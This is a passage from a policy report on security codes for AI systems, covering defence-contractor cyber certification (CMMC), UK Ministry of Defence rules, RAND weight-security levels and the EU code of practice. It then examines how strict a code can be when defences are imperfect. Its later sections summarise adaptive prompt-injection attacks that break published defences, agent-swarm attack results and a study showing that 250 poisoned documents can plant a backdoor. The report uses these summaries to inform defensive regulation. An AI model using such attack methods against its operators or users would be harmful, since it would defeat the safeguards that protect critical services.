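
| Level | Information the company handles | Security requirements | Who checks |
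|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not secret | 110 | The company or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | CUI that needs extra protection | The same 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

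At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. The 110 requirements come from SP 800-171, a document by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and include two-factor login and staff training.

Suppose the gearbox firm needs technical data that the air force treats as defence-related CUI. Under the full scheme, the helicopter programme's officials would require Level 2, and the contracting officer would state this in the invitation to bid. The firm would hire an outside assessor to read its policies and technical records, interview its staff and test some of the controls. It could postpone a few less important controls but would have to complete them within 180 days (Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*). It would need its certificate to win the contract, and any subcontractor that received the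 data would also have to meet the requirements.

The department planned to introduce the requirements in four phases. The rule creating the programme took effect on 16 December 2024, according to the Federal Register (2025). Phase I put self-assessments into contracts from 10 November 2025. Phase II was to add outside assessments from 10 November 2026. Phase III would have added Level 3 in November 2027, and Phase IV would have applied the scheme to all relevant contracts from November 2028.

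#### Liability for false statements

A company that makes a false statement in a self-assessment can face a claim under the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government. The government can recover three times its loss plus penalties, and a whistleblower who brings the case can keep a share. The company is liable only if it knew the statement was false, was reckless about whether it was true, or deliberately avoided finding out.

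The government can take action against a contractor over its security without showing that an attacker got in. *Update on the CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the security company Hive Systems, illustrates this with two settlements: $4.6 million from the contractor MORSE Corp and $875,000 from Georgia Tech Research Corporation. According to the Justice Department, MORSE reported in January 2021 that it scored 104 under the NIST requirements, on a scale from –203 to 110. A consultant it had hired told it in July 2022 that the correct score was –142, but MORSE did not correct its score until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it.

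### What promises without checks were worth

MORSE was an extreme case, but auditors had found the same problem elsewhere. The department has required contractors to protect CUI with the 110 measures since the late 2010s, but for years it mostly took their word that they were complying. In 2019 the department's internal watchdog, its Inspector General, reported that contractors were not consistently implementing what their contracts required. According to GAO, that finding led the department to begin CMMC. Congress, in the NDAA for 2020, ordered a framework for contractors' cyber security.

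The Inspector General looked again in 2022, this time at ten research contractors. All ten were in breach of the NIST requirements, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, so a buyer who had relied on their promises to comply would have been wrong about all of them. Ten companies are far too few to give a rate for the whole industry, and a company can breach one of the 110 requirements and still be reasonably secure.

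*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, August 2026) reported that contractors doubted their own self-assessments even as the scores reached a record high. Rising scores could mean better security, more generous marking or both, and only an outside check can show which.

There is much less evidence on whether CMMC prevents breaches. Outside assessment was never a general condition of defence contracts, so nobody has been able to observe its effect. The department's phased timetable would have allowed a fair test, in which the same testers tried to break into similar companies, some of which happened to be assessed earlier than others.

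Passing an assessment also proves less about AI than about ordinary computers. The 110 requirements exist to keep information confidential. The gearbox firm could meet all of them and still train its model on maintenance records that a disgruntled employee of an air force contractor had falsified before the firm received them. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, has criticised CMMC for a similar gap in manufacturing. She complained that it did nothing to make a production line resilient, because "it's all about … data". Section 1513 would fill the gap for AI, if the department carries it out.

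CMMC has also been slow to change. GAO found that it still used the second revision of the NIST requirements, from February 2020, although NIST had issued a third in May 2024. By November 2028, when Phase IV was due, the second revision would have been more than eight years old. That is a long time to leave rules on passwords and firewalls unchanged, and rules on defences against prompt injection would need updating much more often.

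### The suspension

On 13 July 2026, the Department of War suspended Phase II and every later phase. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) gave "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" as the reason. Officials had to remove the outside assessments from active invitations to bid as soon as practicable, and from existing contracts at the next modification. Companies must still protect CUI, assess themselves and accept occasional government inspections. Ramish and Prince point out that companies now depend more on the accuracy of their own statements, so their risk under the False Claims Act may have grown.

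That risk puts some pressure on a company to be honest. But whoever brings the case has to learn of the false statement, often from an employee, and prove that the company knew or should have checked. A small firm that has simply misunderstood the requirements has little to fear from the Act and, without an assessor to tell it, may never find out that it is exposed.

A task force was to recommend changes within 60 days. Davies said in September that the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its questions, and that over half supported a pause and some degree of reform. The respondents were self-selected, and supporting reform does not mean opposing all outside checks. In October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which summarises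 that reporting, mentions clearer guidance for assessors and a possible restart of Phase II on a narrower scale. These steps were still only options at the end of October.

Officials have also declined to rule out cancelling CMMC, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*. This uncertainty puts companies that prepared early at a disadvantage. If the gearbox firm paid for an assessment in spring 2026, a rival that waited can now bid for the same work without one. More companies will probably wait the next time the department announces a deadline, for AI or anything else.

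#### Too few assessors

The department might have had to delay Phase II anyway. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it expected about 80,000 companies to need the outside assessment. GAO counted 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. Since each company would need a new assessment every three years, these organisations would have had to complete about 26,700 a year. That is about 290 each, or more than one every working day.

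GAO warned that the department had no documented plan for such a shortage. Officials told the auditors that they could waive the requirement where necessary, but GAO replied that frequent waivers could undermine the scheme's purpose. GAO did not report how many companies had passed, so it is unclear from the audit how many of the 80,000 the assessors had already covered. Poireault cites an October 2025 survey by the security company CyberSheath, which found that only 1% of contractors felt fully prepared. CyberSheath sells help with compliance, and "fully prepared" is a demanding standard, but most companies would still have been unready if the figure had been ten times higher.

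An AI scheme would start with an even smaller pool of qualified assessors. An assessor who can check that a company uses two-factor login cannot necessarily judge whether it has protected a model against poisoned data. If the department adds AI requirements to CMMC before it has trained people to assess them, it will have to choose between long queues and superficial checks.

### Does certification drive out small suppliers?

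Roughly three-quarters of defence suppliers are small businesses. CSIS reports that the department estimated a first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000, including some $31,000 for the assessor. The rest is mostly staff time and paperwork. The Small Business Administration, the federal agency that represents small firms, puts the total cost as high as $594,000.

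The two figures differ so much largely because the department left out the cost of the security measures themselves, reasoning that contractors handling CUI should have had them for years. The SBA's total includes the new systems and staff that a company with poor security has to pay for. Such a company would therefore still have to pay most of the $594,000 to meet its contracts, even if the department permanently abolished outside assessments.

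The department's reasoning is sound for an established supplier. If the gearbox firm has been handling CUI since 2018 without adequate protection, it has saved money by breaking its contracts, and it cannot fairly attribute the cost of fixing its security to the assessment. But a company new to defence, which has not broken any contract, has to pay for both the security and the assessment before it wins any work. On a fixed-price contract, it can recover the money only by charging more. For a firm with $2 million a year in defence sales, $102,000 spread over three years is $34,000 a year, or 1.7% of that revenue. For a newcomer bidding for a single $200,000 contract, the assessment alone would cost about half the value of the work.

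Many of the companies that could supply the department with AI are newcomers of this kind, so the objection deserves more weight here than in shipbuilding. The largest AI developers can easily afford an assessment. A strict scheme might therefore leave the department dependent on a few of them, which is itself a security risk.

The data on whether companies have left are poor. The department said SBA reports had "confirmed" that CMMC was forcing out innovative companies. But outside assessments had not yet become a general requirement, so any company that left must have done so because of the underlying security costs, in anticipation of Phase II, or because some buyers had demanded certificates early. Ramish and Prince note that the number of small suppliers has fallen significantly over the past 15 years, and CMMC has existed for less than half that time. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue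 CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by the assessment company Redspin were still working towards Level 2 or already had it, but a survey of current suppliers cannot count those that have left. The department could learn more by comparing departures among companies that handle CUI with those among companies that do not.

Some of the cost comes from how the government and large contractors apply the rules. After reading the responses, officials acknowledged that the department's staff mark information as CUI inconsistently. Large contractors, unsure what they might later have to share, often demand Level 2 from small subcontractors that do not need it. Hive Systems describes summaries of 997 responses, in which respondents frequently complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and not knowing what to protect. Some also complained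 about assessors' fees.

Better marking would therefore help small firms without lowering the standard, and AI makes the need more urgent. If the gearbox firm trains a model on maintenance records that count as CUI, it needs to know whether the model weights count too. If they do, every computer that holds a copy may fall under the 110 requirements. A wrong answer either way could cost the firm a lot of money.

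In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argued against loosening the standard. The Cyber AB, the body that accredits the assessors, described the scheme as "the converse of bureaucracy" because private companies run it. A 40-person firm filling in the forms would find that hard to accept, and The Cyber AB has an interest in the scheme's survival. CSIS argues more persuasively that outside checks should stay because stolen weapons data does the same damage whether it comes from a small company or a large one. Several states, including Connecticut and Massachusetts, already give grants towards the cost. It is probably better to spend public money on a small firm's assessment than to let the firm assess itself.

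### The Ministry of Defence's rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence also works through contracts, but gives its buyers more discretion. Under its Cyber Security Model, the team buying a product rates the risk of the contract, and the rating determines which controls in Defence Standard 05-138 the supplier needs. The supplier then answers a questionnaire about its security. If it falls short, it can propose a plan for closing the gaps, and the ministry may accept that plan. A standard contract condition, DEFCON 658, makes the arrangement binding, requires suppliers to report incidents and extends these duties to subcontractors.

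This is closer to the British telecoms code than to CMMC, since a company can explain why it does something differently, which suits a small supplier with an unusual product. But a questionnaire is still self-assessment, and the American experience suggests that the ministry should treat the answers with caution. Britain has no equivalent of the False Claims Act to reward employees who expose false answers. In 2025 the ministry and the certification body IASME introduced Defence Cyber Certification, which provides an outside check at four levels. It will do the most good if buyers require it for the riskier contracts, since requiring it for every contract could lead to the same shortage of assessors.

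These rules cover suppliers' computer systems in general. For AI, the ministry has a separate directive, JSP 936, published in November 2024, which builds on a 2022 policy that military AI must be reliable, robust and secure. The directive binds the ministry's own staff, so it affects the gearbox firm only if the team buying the model writes its requirements into the contract. Section 1513 mandates such terms in the US, but no British law requires the ministry to include them. One buyer might therefore ask where the maintenance records came from and who could have altered them, while another might ask only about passwords and networks.

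The ministry could make its buyers more consistent by attaching the UK's AI Code to its contracts, without needing Parliament's permission. It would first have to qualify the provision on withstanding adversarial attacks, because that provision would be as strict in a contract as in a statute.

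## How strict a code can be when defences are imperfect

The UK Code requires AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". In the next principle, the UK government acknowledges that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after companies apply controls. The two passages are reasonably compatible as advice, but they would conflict as law because an absolute duty to withstand attacks would not allow for any remaining risk.

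Some people who call for a "robust" code want duties precise enough for an inspector to test. Others want protection that would stop a particular attacker, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence agency. Still others want the model itself to withstand attack, so that a hidden instruction has no effect. Drafters can already write testable duties, and they can match protection to a particular attacker for some assets, mainly model weights. But nobody knows how to build a language model that reliably withstands attack, so a code that demands one will either go unenforced or punish companies for something they cannot prevent.

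### Duties an inspector can test

Some provisions of the UK Code are easy to check. Developers and operators must publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities, and an inspector could find out in minutes whether a company has one. Other provisions only look testable. Developers must ensure that everything they release has been through "a security assessment process", but a firm could satisfy this by spending an afternoon on weak attacks. Operators must apply controls in line with their "corporate risk tolerance", so a company that tolerates a lot of risk needs few controls.

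The EU has a similar problem with its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The chapter on safety and security, which covers the most capable models, commits developers to allocate responsibility for risk within the company and to promote a "healthy risk culture". A regulator would have struggled to fine anyone under that text alone. More than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analysed the commitment's wording, context and purpose to establish what it meant, and supplied a detailed checklist for one of the three measures involved.

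A checklist is easier to enforce, but a company can complete one and remain insecure. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens and colleagues (2020) audited three American security standards, which cover federal tax information, payment cards and the electricity grid. They found 148 problems, of varying severity, that could arise even in an organisation that followed each standard exactly. Experts at organisations that used the standards examined 49 of these. They confirmed that 36 existed in their own organisations and thought another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere.

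The researchers looked for gaps in the standards, not benefits, so the audit does not show that anyone would be safer without the standards. The experts checked only a third of the problems, but they rejected very few of those, and the grid standard was one of the compulsory CIP standards. The researchers also found no clear process for reporting a flaw in a standard. An AI code would need such a process even more, because new attacks on AI appear much faster than new ways to break into a substation.

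### Protection against a stated attacker

Whether a server is secure depends on which attackers it has to stop. If a water company keeps its forecasting model on a password-protected server, the model is probably safe from an amateur hacker but not from a foreign intelligence agency.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from an American research organisation, defines five security levels, one for each of five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 ways to steal the weights of a leading AI model and estimated how feasible each would be for each class of attacker.

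| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Moderate efforts by professional hackers | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
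| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

A rule based on this scale can be strict without being absolute. Suppose a defence contract required SL3 for the model that predicts failures in helicopter gearboxes. The firm would clearly have broken the contract if a criminal gang stole the weights from a spare copy on an engineer's laptop, but it might not have if a foreign state stole them through an unknown flaw in the processor. A defence supplier might already have done some of the work, because SL3 includes the NIST measures that CMMC relies on.

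RAND's researchers warn that their lists of measures are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether limiting the rate at which data leaves a system was extremely useful or useless. A legislator who copied the SL4 list into law would be taking a side in a dispute that no experiment has settled.

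In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. The first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* followed in May 2026, so companies now have written requirements to aim at, but building a working data centre that meets them will take much more work. Infrastructure operators are further behind. RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt the country's critical infrastructure, and concludes that existing requirements and resources do not consistently protect it from foreign states. A code that required a water company to protect its AI from foreign states would set a higher standard than the company can usually meet for its ordinary computers.

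The scale also covers only the theft of weights, leaving out data poisoning and most prompt injection. Weights suit such a scale because they are a large file that few people need to copy, so a company can count the copies and watch what leaves its network. Other secrets are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes another five levels for the know-how behind AI models, but an engineer can give away a valuable technique in a short conversation.

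#### What the EU code asks for

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies the idea of a stated attacker in a code of practice. The chapter is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways. The Commission planned to start enforcing the underlying duties on 2 August 2026. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to those duties, which would exclude a small firm that sells pump schedulers.

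Each developer must set a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its measures should stop. These must include insiders, non-state outsiders and any other attackers the developer expects. The minimum is therefore close to RAND's SL3, although the chapter does not use RAND's levels and mentions its report only as an example of relevant guidance. A developer that expects spies must plan for them too, but the chapter largely leaves the developer to judge whether to expect them.

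To meet the goal, developers follow fairly concrete measures. They keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt the weights, check the backgrounds of staff who could access them and, at least every six months, review who has access. A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in a report to the EU's AI Office. This resembles the British telecoms code, except that developers must explain the change without being asked by a regulator.

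Under this commitment, a developer need not protect a model's weights if anyone can already download a more capable model. This exemption makes sense if the worry is that criminals will misuse a powerful model, but it would not suit infrastructure. A thief could use a water company's stolen forecasting model to rehearse an attack on the company's reservoirs, even if the model is not very capable.

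The chapter is much less specific about how a model must behave under attack. Safety measures must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules. The chapter sets no maximum failure rate, but it does specify how developers must test. They must use state-of-the-art methods, draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and give testers enough time, which for most risks means at least 20 working days. The drafters presumably thought they could define a good test but not what result to require.

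### What 300 clean tests prove

A stricter code could try to specify the result that defences must achieve. For example, a water company might have to send its email-reading model 300 test emails containing hidden instructions, and could connect the model to the pumps only if the model followed none of those instructions.

Let *p* be the share of all such emails that the model would obey. If the testers pick their emails at random, the probability that the model passes all 300 tests is

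(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

When *p* is 1%, a model would pass every test only about 4.9% of the time. After a clean result, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so 3,000 clean tests would lower it to about 0.1%.

The 1% limit is useful evidence about accidents. Ordinary emails with confusing wording arrive more or less at random, so the limit holds for them as long as the test emails resemble the real ones. But attackers choose their emails deliberately, and the limit doesn't cover the worst email they could write. Suppose the model would obey only one in 1,000 of the hidden instructions that testers might write. It would pass all 300 tests about 74% of the time. An attacker who found one wording that worked could then reuse it, and the failure rate for that attacker's emails would be close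 to 100%.

More tests do not solve this problem. Three million clean results would lower the limit to about one in a million, but an attacker needs only one email that works and has good reason to look for it where the testers did not.

### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, usually after testing against a fixed list of known attacks or a weak automated attacker. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, attack models trained by trial and error, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the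 defences.

For example, MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adapted ones. Filters, which use a separate model to screen inputs, did little better. Human attackers did best. In a subset of cases used to compare them with automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively broke every case.

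These figures show whether someone can break a defence, but they don't measure how often anyone will. The researchers had plenty of computing power and received feedback that a criminal might not get. But keeping the defence secret gave only modest protection. Attacks on a defence that compares two runs of the same model succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how the defence worked and 95% when the attacker did.

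Whether a product passes a security test can depend on how strong the attacker is. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard blocked every attack from a fixed list, but 28% succeeded once a cheap automated attacker could adapt them. Nasr and colleagues, who spent far more effort, had got past the same filter 71% of the time. The two tests differed in other ways too, but if a code only required a filter to stop half of all attacks, PIGuard would pass on the adaptive *AutoDojo* result and fail on Nasr and colleagues' result.

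#### Newer models

Models have improved since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. An attempt succeeded if the model did something harmful and its reply to the user didn't reveal this. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

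A success rate of 0.5% can still let a persistent attacker through. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that the contestants were running out of ideas. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 139 attempts and a 95% chance after about 600. Real attackers would probably need more attempts, because the contestants could see the conversation that led up to the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. A water company that monitored its incoming email might also notice 600 strange messages.

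The organisers repeated the contest several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and the companies trained their models to resist such attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI built an automated attacker and used it to make GPT-5.6 "highly robust" to prompt injection. By autumn, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the contest succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

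That last figure comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study from November. The study also shows why the figure should not be too reassuring. It used 100 scenarios in which a model carries out a task for a user and reads a hidden instruction along the way. The instruction asks for something harmless and unrelated, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the model is booking a tutor. A team of 16 AI agents searched for wording that would make the model follow the instruction, sharing notes and making up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table gives the results when the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study.

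| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | After up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |

These results may overstate how often a real attack would succeed, because the instructions used were harmless. A model that follows an instruction to record a stray blood pressure reading might still refuse to stop a pump, because doing so is dangerous. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker could build a harmful act out of harmless steps. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They also switched off the safeguards that Google runs outside the Gemini models. In a separate test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with its safeguards on, a different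 attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

The most awkward result for anyone writing a code is that Gemini 4 Argon's resistance depended on which model the attacking agents ran on. When they ran on any of three older Gemini models, it resisted every scenario for the first 150 attempts. Its resistance fell to 87% only when the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself. A regulator could therefore test a model with the best attacker available, find no failures, and see the unchanged model fail a few months later. Open-weight models also did poorly, so a power company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers gains control over it but may lose a good deal of resistance to attack.

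AI companies do not promise to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares it to scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

### Controls outside the model

Defences that limit what a fooled model can do have held up better. *AutoDojo* covers ten defences, and several that control the whole system, instead of instructing the model or filtering its inputs, still protected against adaptive attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one, Progent, which checks each action a model tries to take against a set of permissions. Progent's developers reported that adaptive attacks succeeded only about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, but what happened to the 12 earlier defences is a good reason to be cautious about that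 figure. Progent's use of a language model to write the permissions is also an obvious weak point.

A water company can avoid that weakness by having engineers write the rule. For example, the control software could block any request from the email-reading model that would leave fewer than three pumps available at a site. An attacker might still fool the model, but could not use it to empty the reservoir all at once.

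An inspector can test this kind of rule properly without devising a clever email. Following the NCSC's advice to assume the worst, the inspector plays the part of a fully compromised model and sends requests straight to the control software. If the software accepts only a few dozen kinds of request, the inspector can try them all, including combinations of them. The result holds however persuasive the next attacker is, provided the control software has no other flaws.

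Under such a rule, an attacker could still take a healthy pump out of service every day and wear out the others. The rule also does little about the forecasting model, which produces a number that the company acts on. If false pressure readings make the forecast too low, the reservoir may run dry even though every pump is working as the rules allow.

### Evasion and the guarantee that mathematics can give

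Researchers have worked on evasion for longer than on prompt injection, but defences against it have also been disappointing. Nasr and colleagues note that simple variants of known attacks have regularly broken defences published at leading conferences. Training has given meaningful protection only when developers searched for the most damaging inputs throughout training, and only against the kinds of change they had searched for.

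For models that process numbers, however, a technique called randomised smoothing can give a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out the standard version in 2019. Suppose a model reads 100 pressure sensors, in bar, and decides whether demand that evening will be high or normal. The software makes thousands of copies of the readings, adds a little random noise to every reading in each copy, runs the model on all the copies and takes the majority answer. The noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. If the winning answer comes up in a share *p* of the noisy copies, nobody can alter the majority answer by making a change smaller than

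*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is how many standard deviations above the average a point must be for a share *p* of the bell curve to lie below it. For *p* = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with noise of σ = 0.5 bar, *R* is about 0.64 bar.

*R* limits the total change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each reading. An attacker could shift one sensor by 0.64 bar, or all 100 by 0.064 bar, and the answer would stay the same. Unlike the result from the 300 test emails, this one holds even if the attacker chooses the worst possible change within that limit. The software needs random sampling only to estimate *p*, and the attacker cannot bias the sample because the defender draws the noise.

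A code could in principle require a certified radius of a given size, which would be a true outcome duty on the model, but it would give little protection in this example. If each reading normally varies by 0.3 bar, an attacker could shift all 100 by that amount without triggering a simple alarm. The total change would be 3 bar, nearly five times the certified limit. The company could increase the limit by adding more noise, but that would also hide real changes in pressure and make the model less accurate. The proof also shows only that the answer stays the same, not that it was right.

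#### Why the guarantee does not carry over to language models

Noise can be added to a pressure reading in measured amounts, such as half a bar, but not to a word such as "pump". Researchers can instead delete or swap words at random, which lets them certify that changing a few words will not alter a model's answer. But an attacker who plants an instruction in an email can write the entire email, so a guarantee that covers only small changes misses most of what the attacker would do.

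A two-word change can also reverse an instruction, as with "stop pump 3" and "do not stop pump 3". A model certified to ignore every two-word change would have to treat these instructions alike, which would make it useless for scheduling repairs.

The forecasting model gives one of two answers, so the software can take a vote. But an agent that reads an email, looks up a maintenance record and then changes a schedule may take a slightly different route every time, so thousands of runs may not produce a clear winner. Running the agent that many times for every email would also be expensive. A developer might still certify a small part of the system, such as a classifier that sorts emails into "repair" and "other", but this would not make the whole agent secure.

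### Poisoned training data

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether very large models are hard to poison. Developers once had some reason to hope so, because a few bad documents would disappear among billions of good ones. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or weights, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model reads a particular trigger phrase. In this case, the model would produce gibberish.

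The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers adapt a finished model. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

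This does not prove that 250 documents would be enough to compromise a commercial model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and today's leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor would survive the further training developers do before release, and in some of their experiments extra training on clean data gradually weakened backdoors.

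The result is still a reason to avoid percentages in a code. If developers had to verify 99.9% of their training data, the remaining 0.1% for the 13-billion-parameter model could hold about 155,000 poisoned documents of the size the researchers used, more than 600 times as many as they needed. Testing the finished model would not help much either. The poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, so random tests would almost certainly miss it, whether developers ran 300 or 300,000.

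This makes the UK Code's retreat from validating public data to documenting its source look more sensible. The Code also recommends recording each web page's address and collection date, so that a developer who hears about a poisoned page can check whether the model learned from it. The water company can go further with its forecasting model because it owns the meters. It can ensure that nobody alters the archive without leaving a record, and an inspector can test this by trying to make an unrecorded change.

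### Where a code can demand results

An outcome duty works when the company controls the outcome and an inspector can check it without predicting every attack. Many of the duties that meet these conditions concern the system around the model. A process duty is better when success depends on what an unknown attacker will think of next.

| Subject | Kind of duty | What a code could require |
|---|---|---|
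| Permissions | Outcome | A fully compromised model cannot send a command outside a fixed list |
| Recovery | Outcome | Staff can run the service without the model, and restore a clean version within a set time |
| The company's own training data | Outcome | Nobody can change the data without leaving a record |
| Theft of weights | Outcome for named controls, process for the rest | Registered and encrypted copies, with regular attempts by testers to steal them |
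| Evasion of a model that processes numbers | Mostly process | Testing by attackers who adapt, and a certified limit where one is large enough to matter |
| Prompt injection | Process | Testing by attackers who adapt, followed by repairs and new tests |
| Poisoned public data | Process | Records of sources, checks before training and a plan for replacing the model |

Some people would still prefer an absolute duty to withstand attack. If a company had to pay whenever an attack succeeded, it would spend more on security and might decide that it did not need a language model connected to its pumps. That is a reasonable argument for changing who is liable, but a weaker one for putting the duty in a code, which is meant to help engineers know what to do. A rule that every attack must fail gives no useful guidance to an engineer who has already limited the model's permissions and tested it thoroughly.

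The outcome duty on permissions can achieve much of the same effect. A water company should connect a model to its pumps only if it can show that the model could not cut off the supply even if compromised. The company can always meet this duty, if necessary by limiting the model to drafting repair schedules that an engineer enters by hand.

Process duties need just as much precision, or companies will satisfy them with easy tests. Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had performed very well against fixed lists of attacks, so a rule that only required testing would have approved them. The rule would have to specify that testers know how the defence works and can adapt to it, how capable their attacking model must be, and how many attempts they get. The number of attempts alone can decide the result. If a code required a model to resist 80% of the scenarios that Kurakin and colleagues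 used, Gemini 4 Argon would pass if testers got 150 attempts and fail if they got 320.

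## Whether developers can follow a code

A developer can break a rule without meaning to. It may not realise that the rule covers its product, or it may run the tests it thinks the rule requires and learn from an inspector that they were the wrong ones. A provision is usable if a developer can answer five questions about it in advance:

1. Does it apply to us?
2. What do we have to do?
3. When have we done enough?
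4. What will it cost?
5. How do we prove that we did it?

The UK Code's provision on cryptographic hashes does well on all five. It applies to any developer that makes model components available to others. The developer runs a standard tool on each file and publishes the result, which takes minutes, and anyone who downloads the file can repeat the calculation. The provision on withstanding adversarial attacks does badly, because a developer can tell that it applies but not what would satisfy it or how much to budget. Ease of compliance cannot be the only reason for choosing a provision, however, since a hash does not protect against hidden instructions.

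A demanding rule can also be usable. If a code required 320 attempts per scenario by testers who know how the defence works, a developer might strongly object to the cost but could at least estimate it.

### A thousand pieces of advice

The best evidence on how often security advice is clear enough to follow comes from a study of advice on household devices. *Security Best Practices* (Barrera, Bellman and van Oorschot, 2022) examined 1,013 pieces of advice that the UK government had collected for its code on connected devices. The advice came from 69 documents by 49 organisations.

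They called a piece of advice actionable if its intended readers could carry it out through a known and unambiguous series of steps. A researcher decided this by answering a sequence of yes-or-no questions: whether the wording was clear and kept to one subject, whether the advice described a goal more than a way of reaching it, whether it described or implied steps, and whether someone could take those steps with reasonable resources. For example, "Endpoints must always use standard cryptographic algorithms" does not count as actionable because it names a kind of technique but gives no steps.

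Only 320 items, or 32%, were actionable. About a quarter of the full list was too unclear to use or covered several subjects at once. No item failed for being too expensive, so the problem was vagueness rather than excessive ambition. But even among the 320 actionable items, 214 required a security expert on at least one reading.

Although 68% of items failed, developers might do better than that suggests, because the researchers assessed only the text. They did not watch anyone follow the advice, and an experienced engineer may already know what a standard algorithm is. The labels were also partly a matter of opinion. When two of the researchers sorted small samples without the chain of questions, they agreed on 30% to 40% of items. With the questions, average agreement among all three reached 73% on a final sample of 20, counting near misses as agreement. One researcher then labelled the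 whole list alone.

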